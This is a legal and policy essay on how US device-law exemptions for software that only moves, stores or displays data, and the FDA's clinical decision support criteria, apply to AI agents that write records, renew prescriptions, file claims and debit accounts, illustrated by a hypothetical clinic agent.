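# Exemptions for software that only handles data, and AI agents that act

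## How the exemptions work and what an agent changes

Many regulatory regimes exempt some categories of software or services, either entirely or from the heavier duties. One common kind of exemption covers software that handles information and leaves any action to someone else. In the United States, the data-transfer exclusion removes software that only transfers, stores, converts or displays medical device data from the legal definition of a medical device. In the European Union, Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a company treat certain AI systems as lower-risk if they do only narrow procedural, preparatory or similar work. Financial, privacy and communications law contain similar exemptions. Most of these exemptions rest on the assumption that a person looks at the information and decides what happens next.

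AI agents put that assumption in doubt. An agent can read a test result, renew a prescription and bill for the visit, often through the same database connections that exempt software has used for years. Whether an exemption still covers the software depends on the wording of each law, and lawmakers wrote most of that wording before agents were in common use.

### Agents, reading and writing

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools to change things outside the conversation. The EU AI Act does not define the term, so *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) draws on descriptions from EU institutions. The paper describes an agent as breaking a goal into smaller tasks, calling on external software, carrying out intermediate steps without a person approving each one, changing the state of other systems (by sending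 emails, executing transactions or editing databases) and revising its plan when it sees the results. Agents vary greatly in how much they do alone, from those that ask for confirmation before every action to those that run from start to finish.

The model inside an agent still only produces text, which a tool call turns into an action. The developer gives the model a list of functions in other systems, for example one that looks up a patient and one that sends a prescription. When the model's output contains a properly formatted request for one of these functions, the surrounding program runs it and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. Computer-use agents operate ordinary programs through the screen without such a list, clicking and typing as an office worker would.

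A call that reads fetches information from another system without changing it. A call that writes creates, changes, sends or deletes a record there, and write access is the permission to do so. The code for the two can look nearly identical, with the same login and database but a different command. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product that does both. Its *Amazon Connect Health* page describes agents that answer patients' phone calls for clinics and hospitals. One function answers questions about parking or opening hours and "doesn't change anything on the patient's behalf". Another books, moves and cancels appointments. A caller can use both in one conversation and may never notice the difference.

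Reading has risks too, since an agent that misreads a result will carry the mistake into whatever it does next. But a wrong write may take effect before anyone notices it. Some writes also matter more than others. For example, posting a letter matters more than saving a draft of it. A consequential action is a step by software that changes someone's health care, money, rights or legal position without a further human decision.

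### The clinic agent

Suppose a medical practice gives one agent all the paperwork that follows a routine blood test, for a patient who takes a long-term medicine. Call it the clinic agent. It carries out six steps:

1. It reads the laboratory result.
2. It writes the result into the patient's chart and updates the medication list.
3. It sends a prescription renewal to a pharmacy.
4. It files a claim with the patient's insurer.
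5. It collects the patient's share of the bill from a linked bank account.
6. It sends the record to a specialist.

Only step 1 is pure reading. Step 2 changes a record inside the practice, and whether it counts as a consequential action is debatable, because another clinician will often read the chart before acting on it. From step 3 onward, the steps have effects outside the practice. If nobody at the practice approves them, the patient gets a drug, the insurer gets a demand for payment, money leaves the bank account and a specialist's office receives confidential information. In step 6, the agent chooses both the file and the recipient, although the step looks like the most passive of these because it only moves a file.

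The clinic agent is a composite, but companies already sell or test most of its parts. Amazon Connect Health takes requests for refills and renewals and coordinates with the pharmacy through the clinic's electronic health record, but requests for controlled substances always go to a pharmacist. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports that the product can now handle these calls on its own, including outside office hours, and passes urgent calls and frustrated callers to staff. Temple Health in Philadelphia has used it since June 2026 to verify patients' identities on thousands of calls a week and plans to extend it to prescriptions.

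Steps 4 and 6 also have close matches. CVS Health, Cigna and two health software companies, Abridge and Ambience, are testing OpenAI's computer-use agents on referrals and on prior authorizations, the approvals that insurers require before some treatments. These agents navigate health record systems and insurers' portals directly (Landi, 2026, *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*). Oracle Health's agent can now assign billing codes for professional fees automatically (Pennic, 2026, *Oracle Health Launches Automated Coding, Dictation, and AI Chart Review*). Claims need these codes to show the insurer what the clinician did. The nearest match for step 5 comes from outside medicine. Nannini and colleagues list accounting agents that extract data from invoices, check them against purchase orders, route them for approval and trigger payment through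 banking connections.

### Why lawmakers exempted passive software

Until 2011, software that moved data from medical devices was by default in class III, the most heavily regulated category, where a maker needs approval before it can sell. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not been enforcing that requirement. *Medical Devices; Medical Device Data Systems* (2011) moved these products to class I, the lightest category, and dropped the requirement that makers notify FDA before sale. FDA reasoned that how strictly it regulates a product should depend mainly on the risk to the patient if the product fails. When a data system fails, data arrive wrong or incomplete, and a patient may get the wrong diagnosis or treatment. FDA thought that general duties, above all quality controls on design, were enough to contain this risk. It also knew of no reported injuries suggesting that the software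 was unreasonably dangerous when laypeople used it.

In that account of harm, bad data hurt the patient because someone relies on them to diagnose or treat, and that person has a chance to notice that a number looks odd. FDA therefore excluded from the category any product whose data people would rely on "in deciding to take immediate clinical action", when there is little time to check them.

Cost was the other consideration, because a hospital that built its own link between two devices could become a device manufacturer under the 2011 rule, with duties to run a quality system and report injuries. Commenters asked for 18 to 24 months to comply because many hospitals would be starting from scratch, but FDA gave them 12 months from the date the rule took effect. The agency did not want to go further into ordinary computing, and it left general IT equipment outside the device rules, along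 with what it called manual office functions "simply automated for the ease of the user", such as typing up a report.

Three years later, the *FDASIA Health IT Report* (2014), by FDA, the federal health IT office ONC and the communications regulator FCC, extended the reasoning to nearly all health software. Congress had asked for a framework that would promote innovation, protect patients and avoid duplicate regulation. The agencies sorted software functions by risk. Billing, claims processing and scheduling posed "limited or no risk to patient safety" and needed no additional oversight. Order entry, medication management and health data exchange carried risks that were generally low compared with their benefits, so FDA did not intend to focus on them even if they met the definition of a device. It would focus on functions such as robotic surgical planning.

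FDA then announced in 2015 that it would not regulate medical device data systems at all. The law firm Cooley's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Devices that Store and Transfer Data* gives the agency's reasons as "the low risk they pose to patients" and their importance to digital health. In Congress, Representatives Marsha Blackburn and Gene Green wanted a law that would remove the lowest-risk software from FDA's oversight and give innovators certainty, according to Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act Seen as Status Quo for CDS Software*. The version that Congress enacted in December 2016 excludes several software functions from the definition of a device. FDA's *Report on Non-Device Software Functions* (2018) lists administrative support of a health care facility first in its summary of these functions.

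These judgments were sensible for the software of the time, and they still look right for a program that only displays a result. They apply less well to agents than the category names suggest. The agencies rated billing as harmless to patient safety, which it mostly is, but they were not considering whether software might take money from the wrong account. "Provider order entry" got its low rating as a tool that a provider uses to enter an order. When FDA exempted automated office work, its example was a program that did a typewriter's job, whereas the clinic agent also does much of the clerk's job.

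According to the 2014 report, an advisory group of 28 outside members tried a risk matrix on real kinds of software and found complex functions hard to categorize because so much depended on context. The group wanted a system for tracking injuries and near misses from software that regulators were not overseeing.

### The five elements of a carve-out

A typical exemption has five parts: a list of permitted verbs, a limiting word, the maker's stated purpose, a bar on altering or controlling something, and an assumption that a person will make the decision. Few provisions spell out all five, and the last is often unstated. The 2011 rule is a useful example because FDA explained nearly every word of it.

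The exemption covers software that transfers, stores, converts or displays data. Elsewhere the list may include "prepare". FDA had also proposed "exchange", but removed it because the word might suggest an active role in generating or manipulating data. The agency interpreted the remaining verbs narrowly. Software doesn't qualify if it turns a table of numbers into a graph or emails a doctor when the data look abnormal. A system that can order tests or medications doesn't qualify either.

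Without such a gloss, the verbs are much looser than they seem. "Transfer" describes what happens to data, and technically steps 3 to 6 of the clinic agent's work all transfer data. A prescription renewal is a short message to a pharmacy's computer, and a bank debit is a short message to a bank's. These messages have consequences because the recipients are ready to act on them. "Prepare" is loose in a different way, because an agent can prepare a claim so completely that filing it takes one click, and the person who clicks may add very little.

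The exemptions also contain a limiting word, usually "only", "solely" or "narrow". Under the 2011 rule, a data system "acts only as the mechanism" for moving or showing data, and any additional function disqualifies it. This works well for a product with fixed features, but an agent's functions depend on which tools somebody has connected to it and on the plan it makes that day. A regulator could judge the whole agent by its most active function, so that an agent able to debit a bank account would also be regulated when it reads a laboratory result. Or the regulator could judge each function separately, as the three agencies preferred in 2014, and exempt the reading while regulating the debit. The second approach works better for a suite of separate modules than for an agent, because the result an agent reads in step 1 determines what it sends in step 3, and a reviewer who examines either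 step alone will miss errors that pass between them.

Most carve-outs also depend on what the maker says the product is for in labels, instructions, marketing and technical documents. US device law calls this the intended use, and EU law the intended purpose. A regulator can check it before anything goes on sale, and the maker is not responsible for every unexpected thing a customer does. In 2011 FDA could draw a fairly clear line between a hospital that used software as it came and one that modified it into a medical data system and so became a manufacturer. With an agent, the customer can change what the product does by typing an instruction or granting one more permission, and it is hard to say whether that is use or modification. Amazon Connect Health offers such a choice as an ordinary option, letting each health system decide whether the agent books appointments directly or passes the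 patient's preferences to staff. The same product with the same marketing may therefore change the schedule in one hospital and only prepare the change in another. A general computer-use agent has an even wider purpose. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider should start from an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. That seems right, though the inventory goes out of date whenever a customer connects a new tool.

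Agents seem most obviously to break the bar on altering or controlling. FDA illustrated this bar with an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate. A data system may pass along a signal that changes the rate, but it may not originate the signal. An agent that decides on an action and sends the command is an originator by any ordinary reading. But FDA's bar protects only the data and any connected medical device, and an agent can originate a prescription, an insurance claim or a bank debit without controlling a pump. Whether an agent breaks such a bar therefore depends largely on what the rule says may not be altered or controlled, and lawmakers chose that wording with older products in mind.

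The remaining issue is the human decision. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents, by definition, break existing regulation's premise that AI systems are static objects whose effects always pass through a human user. This may be slightly too strong, since many agents on the market stop for approval. Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* describes one that listens to a medical visit and drafts orders for tests, prescriptions and referrals, which a physician then reviews and approves. The physician still makes the decision, at least formally, but approval is a setting that companies can relax as they gain confidence.

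Utah has a pilot that relaxes human review on a schedule. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions from a list of about 190 medicines through an AI service called Doctronic, for $4. Under the design described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out, and the next 1,000 afterward. From then on the system works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. The pilot has lagged behind this design, with the AI completing fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. State and federal laws do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), and Utah officials had to waive the requirements. The state's medical board wants the pilot halted,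 as Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. Under the design, the same software sends the same kind of message to the same pharmacies in all three phases. An exemption that presumes a human decision fits the first phase, but by the third, most requests no longer involve one.

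## US device law: software that only moves, stores or shows data

FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, which for most software means that the maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Since 2016, US law has excluded several kinds of software from that definition. Their makers don't need FDA clearance before selling them, and device law does not require the makers to register, run a quality system or report injuries. An agent that falls outside these exclusions is a device only if it also meets the definition. Some of what the clinic agent does is neither excluded nor covered by the definition.

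### From the strictest class to none

Any new type of device that reached the market after May 1976 goes into class III automatically until FDA reclassifies it. Data software was in class III before 2011 for this reason, not because FDA had found it dangerous. In 2011, FDA created the category "medical device data system" and put it in class I. But a data system with even one extra use, such as an alarm, stayed in class III unless it belonged to another device type with its own classification.

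In its guidance *Medical Device Data Systems, Medical Image Storage Devices* (2015), FDA stopped enforcing even the class I duties. The software was still legally a device, and FDA could have resumed enforcement by revising the guidance. In December 2016, Congress made that much harder with the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That section removes five kinds of software function from the device definition. In the FDA webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), agency official Sonja Fulmer explained that the Cures Act wrote many of FDA's existing policies on low-risk software into law.

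FDA then had to update its own regulations to match. *Medical Devices; Medical Device Classification Regulations* (2021) amended eight of them, without a round of public comment because Congress had already changed the law. The regulation on data systems, 21 CFR 880.6310, now covers only "a hardware device". As a result, a modem made specially for carrying medical device data is still a class I device, but the program that sends a laboratory result through it is not a device. FDA does not enforce the rules for hardware that only helps to move, store, convert or show data, so the modem's maker also has little to do.

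The change also matters for agents because the 2011 regulation, which barred data systems from controlling other medical devices, no longer covers software. That leaves the statute, which FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) reproduces. Its data-transfer exclusion covers functions intended "for transferring, storing, converting formats, or displaying" laboratory results and other device data, along with clinicians' findings about them and general background information. It does not cover functions intended to "interpret or analyze" such data.

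This text omits both the word "solely" and the bar on control. FDA carried both over into its guidance, which binds neither the agency nor companies. A company could therefore argue that its software qualifies under the statute even though it fails FDA's version of the test. That argument probably helps less than it seems to, because software that creates a command for an infusion pump is not transferring device data in any ordinary sense. It would fall outside the statute's four verbs even without the two added limits.

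### FDA's four questions

FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online tool for software makers, turns the data-transfer exclusion into four questions:

1. Is the function solely intended to transfer, store, convert or display medical device data and results?
2. Does it control or alter the functions or parameters of any connected medical device?
3. Does it generate alarms or alerts, prioritize information on a display that shows several patients, or provide active monitoring so that staff can act immediately?
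4. Does it analyze or interpret the data?

If a maker answers yes to the first question and no to the others, its software is "likely not a device". With any other combination of answers, the software may be a device, and the maker moves on to the test for clinical decision support, which is software that advises clinicians.

The exemption is for software functions that are solely for moving, storing, converting or showing data. In FDA's examples, one program sends a ventilator's carbon dioxide readings to a central database, another displays a stored electrocardiogram, and a third sends a parent the temperature of a child who is in the school nurse's room. "Solely" applies to each function, not to the product as a whole. FDA defines a function as a distinct purpose of a product, so a product that stores, transfers and analyzes data has three functions. Storing and transferring can be exempt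 even though analyzing is not.

Conversion has to follow what FDA calls "a preset specification", as when software turns a pulse oximeter's digital output into a printable format. In 2011 the agency listed PDF and HL7, a standard format for exchanging health data, as acceptable target formats. A language model that summarizes a laboratory result in its own words follows no preset specification in this sense, even when the summary is accurate. A maker could dispute this because the statute contains only the words "converting formats", but a free-form summary is very different from a file conversion.

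**Controlling a connected device.** FDA interprets control broadly: under the 2011 rule, software controls a connected device even if it only sets the device's clock or updates its database. But the ban on control applies only to medical devices. A patient's chart is usually not a medical device under the 2016 law, and neither is an insurer's website or an ordinary pharmacy computer. An agent could delete an allergy from the chart and order the wrong drug, and its maker could still truthfully answer no to the second question.

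FDA explained why it drew the bar this way when it answered a 2008 comment on the proposed rule. The commenter worried that data systems also send signals to the devices they are connected to. FDA replied in the final rule that those devices had their own safeguards, set by their device class, which would address the risks of the data they received. An infusion pump has such safeguards, but device law provides none for a medication list, so the reasoning doesn't carry over to an agent that edits one.

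The problem for orders arises at the first question instead, because ordering is a different use from moving data. But FDA kept ordering systems out of the category in 2011 only to define the category's limits, and it declined to consider how it would treat anything outside them. If the answer to the first question is no, the maker of an ordering agent therefore can't use this exclusion, but can conclude little else from that answer.

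FDA adds in its guidance that exempt software does "not modify the data", so an agent that alters a potassium value on its way to the chart is not exempt. But this condition concerns medical device data. In 2011 the agency excluded information typed in by hand from that category unless a medical device later transmits it electronically. Allergies and medication lists are often typed in, so the condition may not apply to them.

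**Alarms and priorities.** FDA distinguishes displaying data from raising an alarm about it, as it did for continuous glucose monitors. A parent can follow a diabetic child's readings on a second display, and until 2021 one regulation covered both the display and its alarms. FDA then removed the receiving and displaying of readings from that regulation but kept the alarm, under the new title "continuous glucose monitor secondary alarm system". In the agency's view, an alarm involves analysis because it requires determining that a reading is bad.

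It is less clear whether the exemption covers live monitoring without an alarm. The 2011 rule kept such monitoring out of the category. The law firm Akin Gump's *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions* (2017) pointed out that Congress had not repeated this limit, so the new exclusion might be wider than the old category. FDA's guidance now allows exempt software to carry data used in active monitoring, but still treats software as a device if it is meant to make staff immediately aware of a patient who may need intervention. A live feed of heart rhythms could fit either description.

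The third question concerns software that gets a person's attention. An agent that puts the worst results from several patients at the top of a physician's inbox is close to what FDA has in mind. The question does not cover an agent that responds to a bad result by changing the prescription without raising an alarm or prioritizing anything.

FDA sets a low threshold for what counts as analyzing or interpreting data. Laboratory information systems are generally exempt, but under the 2019 guidance a function that flags a result as out of range remains a device function, even though it only compares one number with two others. Agents will usually not qualify for the exemption, because an agent that chooses its next step based on a result has interpreted that result.

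Because the rules depend on the maker's intent, a company might avoid them by selling an agent that "moves results between systems" and leaving each clinic to write the instruction that makes the agent evaluate them. Akin Gump notes that the main evidence of intended use has been what the maker claims about a product, and generally not what the product can do. The firm expected the word "function" in the 2016 law to blur that distinction. The gap between claims and abilities is especially wide for general-purpose agents.

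### Administrative software and patient records

Two neighboring exclusions also matter to the clinic agent. One, section 520(o)(1)(A), covers software intended "for administrative support of a health care facility". Its listed examples include financial records, claims and billing information, appointment schedules, admissions, inventory, the determination of health benefit eligibility, and laboratory workflow. FDA had never regarded most of these functions as devices.

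This exclusion has almost none of the usual limits. It has no limiting word, does not ban analysis and does not require a professional to review anything. Some items on the list are decisions or predictions, such as determining whether a patient is eligible for benefits or forecasting costs from past claims. An agent can therefore do administrative work from start to finish without losing the exemption, but calling clinical work "administrative" does not exempt it. In the step on administrative support, FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator* repeats that a laboratory system's out-of-range flag is a device function, even though laboratory workflow is on the list.

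Section 520(o)(1)(C) covers electronic patient records and has many more conditions. The software must be intended to transfer, store, convert or display "the equivalent of a paper medical chart". Health care professionals, or people they supervise, must have created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records. The records must be part of health IT certified under a voluntary program of ONC, the federal health IT office. The function must not be intended to interpret or analyze the records to diagnose or treat disease.

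FDA revised its list of examples in 2019 to fit these conditions, drawing some fine distinctions. It changed the description of software that helped clinicians by "assessing the need for immunization" to software for "documenting" that need. It also changed the description of apps that let patients "track" their inhaler use to say "record" instead. An app for sending photographs of a wound to a clinician did not qualify because FDA thought it went beyond a paper chart. However, FDA chose not to enforce the device rules against it.

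eHI's *FDA Continues Implementation of 21st Century Cures Health IT Software Provisions*, a commentary by the health IT consultant Mark Segal, calls the definition narrow. It treats a modern record system as a digital version of paper, and Segal found it unclear how much of such a system it covers. A paper chart never updated itself, which makes an agent's edits an especially awkward fit.

The condition about health care professionals is the hardest for an agent to meet. The statute's wording is fairly broad, with four verbs joined by "or" that apply to the records. If a nurse created the chart years ago, or a doctor looks at it next month, a company could argue that the condition is met no matter who made today's entry. FDA's guidance describes the condition more strictly, as covering functions that health care professionals or supervised individuals perform. An agent is not a health care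 professional, and "individuals" ordinarily means people. On FDA's reading, an entry that an agent writes and nobody checks falls outside the exclusion. Neither text mentions software as a possible author, so whether such an entry qualifies remains open.

The certification condition restricts less software than its place in the statute suggests. The statute requires only that the records be part of certified technology, so an outside company's agent could meet the condition by writing into a certified record system. FDA interprets the condition as requiring that the software function itself be certified, but it has chosen not to enforce device requirements against a function that fails only this condition.

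### Products that mix exempt and regulated functions

When a product combines exempt functions with regulated ones, section 520(o)(2) bars FDA from regulating the exempt functions as devices. But when FDA reviews the regulated functions, it may assess how the exempt ones affect them.

FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) sets out the assessment in two steps. The maker first determines whether the exempt function affects the safety or effectiveness of the regulated one. If it does, the maker determines whether the effect could add risk or harm performance. The guidance suggests checking, for example, whether one function supplies data for a critical calculation in the other, whether they share code, and whether one can write to memory the other uses. The maker must document the whole assessment and may have to show it to an inspector. An application for clearance or approval needs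 to cover only harmful effects and any benefits the maker wants to advertise on the label.

FDA also advises makers to keep the functions as separate as possible, with separate code and partitioned data, so that a reviewer can judge the regulated part independently. Makers who can't do this should explain how the functions depend on each other and add controls. This advice is especially hard to follow for an agent, because one model carries out all the steps and each step depends on the one before. Putting separate permissions and checks around each tool would help, but a developer can't easily partition the model's reasoning.

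The rule lets FDA assess whether an exempt function damages a regulated one, but not whether a regulated function damages an exempt one or whether two exempt functions cause harm together. If every function of an agent is exempt, there is no device review in which to raise these questions.

It is also unclear what counts as "the product." In 2017 Akin Gump observed that the Act gives no way to find the boundaries of a product that isn't a physical object. The firm also observed that other applications on a shared platform can pose threats that the device software's maker doesn't anticipate or control. For an agent, those applications include every tool that a clinic connects to it.

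### The power to bring software back

Under section 520(o)(3), FDA can return an excluded software function to the device definition if it finds that use of the function "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". To do so, it must publish a notice with its reasons and a proposed order, take comments, and then issue a final order. The law firm Akin Gump considered this process cumbersome and possibly too slow to address a particular safety problem. It also noted that the standard concerns only safety, so FDA would find it hard to return software that doesn't work to the definition unless its failures caused serious harm.

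FDA has been inconsistent about which exclusions this power covers. In a footnote to its 2019 guidance, the agency applied it to the exclusions for administrative software, healthy-lifestyle software, patient records and data transfer. In its 2021 rule, it listed patient records, data transfer and clinical decision support. Akin Gump's reading of the Act matches the 2021 list. If that reading is right, FDA cannot use this power against a billing agent, whatever harm the agent does. The agency could still argue that a particular function is not administrative.

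There is no sign that FDA has used the power. The 2019 guidance and the 2021 rule both describe it without reporting a case. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (June 2026) reviews the exclusions and mentions no function that FDA has brought back under device regulation. This is weak evidence because none of these documents was meant to list uses of the power, but an order restoring device regulation would be a notable omission.

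FDA might have a quicker second route to regulating this software. The Act preserves its authority over software that meets the criteria for class III, for example because it presents a "potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury". Akin Gump thought FDA could meet this standard more easily than the one in section 520(o)(3). The firm also outlined a reading it called potentially aggressive, in which FDA would put software in class III simply because there was too little information to show that lighter controls were enough. That would nearly restore the default that applied to data software until 2011.

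### Steps 1 to 4 of the clinic agent

Whether the data-transfer exclusion covers step 1 depends on why the agent reads the laboratory result. If it fetches a potassium value and shows it to a physician, the exclusion clearly applies. The clinic agent, however, reads the value to check whether the renewal can go ahead. Comparing a result with a range is analysis when a laboratory system does it, and there is no reason to treat an agent differently. Having the physician choose the range in advance probably wouldn't change this, because in 2011 FDA also ruled out alarms "based on preset clinical parameters". This part of step 1 therefore falls outside the exclusion. Since its purpose is to guide treatment, it may well meet the device definition, unless it qualifies as exempt clinical decision support.

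Step 2 consists of two different writes. Copying the laboratory result into the chart unchanged is transfer and storage, and the exclusion covers it even though the agent needs write access. Whether an exclusion covers updating the medication list depends on what the agent does. A drug list is part of a paper chart, and an agent that enters a change the physician has just made is keeping records. If the agent itself determines that a drug should come off the list, it has analyzed the record for the purpose of treatment, which the patient-record exclusion does not allow. An agent that reconciles two conflicting lists, such as the clinic's and the pharmacy's, falls between these cases. Choosing the correct dose from two candidates can be a clinical judgment, even though the agent's maker may regard it as clerical work. FDA's examples do not settle that case, or the status of an entry that no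 professional has reviewed.

At step 3 the agent no longer fits any of the exclusions. Sending a renewal to a pharmacy is not solely transferring device data, and it does more than keep the equivalent of a paper chart. A maker might call it administrative support, but the statutory list does not include prescriptions, and they directly concern treatment. Failing the exclusions does not by itself make the software a device, but a function for sending prescriptions is arguably intended for use in the treatment of disease. The three agencies' 2014 report left order entry outside FDA's focus, though the agencies had in mind a clinician entering the order. An agent that issues the renewal itself could therefore fail every exclusion and still get little attention from FDA.

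Step 4, filing the claim, is simple by contrast. It is processing claims information for a health care facility, so the exclusion in section 520(o)(1)(A) covers it whether or not a clerk approves each claim. The agent may have to interpret the physician's notes to choose a billing code, but this exclusion doesn't prohibit interpretation. An agent can therefore act more freely in this step than in the other three without becoming a device. Device law was never meant to prevent the financial harm that a wrong claim can cause a patient.

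If FDA did regulate the range check in step 1, the multiple-function rule would let it examine whether errors in the medication list could corrupt the check. That would be useful because the agent may rely on the list to decide which range applies. The rule would not give FDA any say over the claim in step 4. The maker would also have little precedent to follow. By June 2026 FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, but according to the Congressional Research Service none appeared to use generative AI, the kind of model that current agents run on. FDA usually evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Makers can now get some planned changes approved in advance, but an approved plan may not cover a new tool that a clinic connects to the agent.

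### Why the law excludes patient records

The hardest questions in step 2 concern the chart, so it would help to know why Congress excluded patient records. Konnoth, in *Are Electronic Health Records Medical Devices?*, finds no clear reason in the statute or its legislative history. Konnoth argues that the exclusion implies that records would otherwise be devices, because Congress would not have needed to exclude them if the definition did not cover them.

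That inference is open to doubt. Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, note that some of the excluded categories arguably never fell under FDA regulation, and they see the 2016 provision as an attempt to clear up confusion. FDA's position is mixed. It treats records that patients keep for themselves as outside the device definition even without the exclusion, provided that their purpose is not diagnosis or treatment. The dispute matters for agents because, when an agent's unreviewed entry fails the conditions of the patient-record exclusion, the software is a device only if record-keeping software could be one without the exclusion.

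The case for calling electronic records devices is that physicians use them for diagnosis and treatment, such as when they check what other drugs a patient takes before prescribing a new one. Konnoth cites 2010 testimony by Jeffrey Shuren, then head of FDA's device center, who said health IT could endanger patients through errors such as opening the wrong patient's record, losing or corrupting data, and miscalculating a dose by several orders of magnitude. A dissent in a 2012 report of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health policy, argued for putting electronic records in class III.

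Regulators have given four main reasons for not regulating health records as devices: clinicians apply their own judgment to what they read, the software changes too often for device review, FDA lacks the capacity, and regulation would slow innovation. Konnoth rejects all four. A physician may notice that an X-ray machine has malfunctioned because the picture is fuzzy, but judgment may not catch a wrong entry in a chart, which can look exactly like a right one. Other devices also receive upgrades, and Congress can give FDA more money. The worry about innovation is relevant to how strictly to regulate records, not to whether they are devices.

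This reply is even stronger when the software is an agent that edits charts. An agent's mistaken entry will typically be fluent, correctly formatted and in the right field. If the same agent then uses the entry to renew a prescription, the clinician who was supposed to catch the error may never see it.

Konnoth's own reason for limiting FDA's role is that electronic records are networked. They feed into other systems, use shared data formats, and affect patients whom the original doctor never meets. FDA is used to judging how a product affects the patient who uses it and has little authority over the many outside parties that keep a data network running, whereas ONC has relationships with those parties. Konnoth would therefore have ONC oversee a record system's networked functions and FDA oversee those that directly and primarily affect a particular patient. Both would oversee decision support,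 with FDA responsible for the quality of the algorithm and ONC for the quality of the data it receives from elsewhere.

An agent's edit would have to be split in the same way. The entry's format and its transmission to other clinics are network matters for ONC. The choice to remove a drug from one patient's list is an algorithm's output about that patient, so under Konnoth's principle it belongs to FDA. Yet Konnoth assigns two functions in the 2014 report, medication management and order entry, to ONC because they connect with other systems and users. That assignment suits software that clinicians use to manage medications and enter orders. When the software makes the choices itself, the assignment conflicts with the principle, and the principle seems the better guide.

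Konnoth's account of indirect harm supports this reading. Konnoth treats a cause as indirect if an independent, voluntary human act comes between it and the effect. A conventional record harms patients indirectly, since someone has to read it and decide what to do. When the clinic agent changes the medication list and then sends a renewal based on it, no clinician's decision comes between the change and the renewal. A pharmacist still stands between the renewal and the patient, so the harm is not wholly direct, but the pharmacist works from the prescription and may never see the chart. Konnoth's argument is therefore a much stronger reason to exclude an agent that copies entries between records than to exclude one that decides what a record should contain.

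## US device law: from recommendations to actions

Before the clinic agent renews a prescription, it checks whether the patient's laboratory result is in range. That check falls outside the data-transfer exclusion because it interprets the result, but it could still be exempt as clinical decision support. Of the five exclusions, only section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers software that analyzes a patient's medical information to advise on treatment. Its demanding conditions are written for software whose advice goes to a clinician, who decides what to do with it.

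### The four criteria

In its January 2026 guidance on decision support, FDA takes four criteria from the statute. A software function stays outside the device definition only if the maker intends it to meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test systems, or signals and patterns from sensors such as ECG leads.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as practice guidelines.
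3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that person recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The first two criteria concern the software's input. FDA describes medical information as the kind that clinicians generally share with each other or with patients when discussing care. Software that turns a laboratory instrument's light reading into a potassium level is a device, but the resulting level, charted as 4.0 mmol/L, is medical information. A single glucose test result is also medical information, whereas the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. A doctor who receives advice based on a potassium level of 4.0 can consider whether that number makes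 sense for the patient, but few doctors could do the same with the light reading.

Criterion 3 requires that the software make its recommendations to a health care professional, which FDA defines as an individual with a license, registration or certification to provide care. FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients or their caregivers as a device. Software for professionals may list options, rank them or suggest next steps, but it may not issue a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive".

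Under criterion 4, the reader must also be able to check the advice and have time to do so. FDA recommends that makers disclose what data the software uses, how they developed and tested the algorithm, and what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data. In one of its examples, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram is a device even though it offers a list and the decision isn't urgent, partly because the doctor can't tell which information it took from the record or what drove the suggestions. Software for urgent decisions always fails this criterion because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the advice. FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure.

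A language model can in principle meet criterion 4, because FDA accepts machine learning as a method a maker may describe. But FDA also wants the clinician to understand how the logic applied to the specific patient. A model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, so the maker would do better to show the clinician the underlying guideline and the patient's data.

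None of the four criteria covers ordering, sending or changing anything. FDA's list of exempt software includes a function that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, using a range that the laboratory or the doctor set in advance. The clinic agent makes much the same comparison in step 1, but it doesn't show anyone the result and uses it to decide whether to send the renewal. The check fails criteria 3 and 4 because no professional receives a recommendation. Software that alerts a clinician to a duplicate prescription can likewise be exempt, but deleting the duplicate is not a recommendation to a clinician.

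### What changed in January 2026

FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave the clinician a single answer instead of a list of options or complete information to consider. Scott Gottlieb, who led FDA from 2017 to 2019, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that such strict classification blocks useful tools inside electronic record systems. A company that sells record software may leave out a helpful feature if including it would make the company a device manufacturer. The rule also worked badly when only one treatment made sense, because the maker could stay exempt by adding worse treatments to the list.

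FDA defended its positions in January 2025, when it denied a formal petition about them. A year later it loosened some of them, which National Law Review describes as ironic. A specific output or directive still fails criterion 3. But FDA now intends not to enforce the device requirements, a policy called enforcement discretion, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function otherwise meets the criteria. The software legally remains a device, as data systems did in 2015. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the revision significant but "a bit confusing", since it keeps the old rule alongside the new exception.

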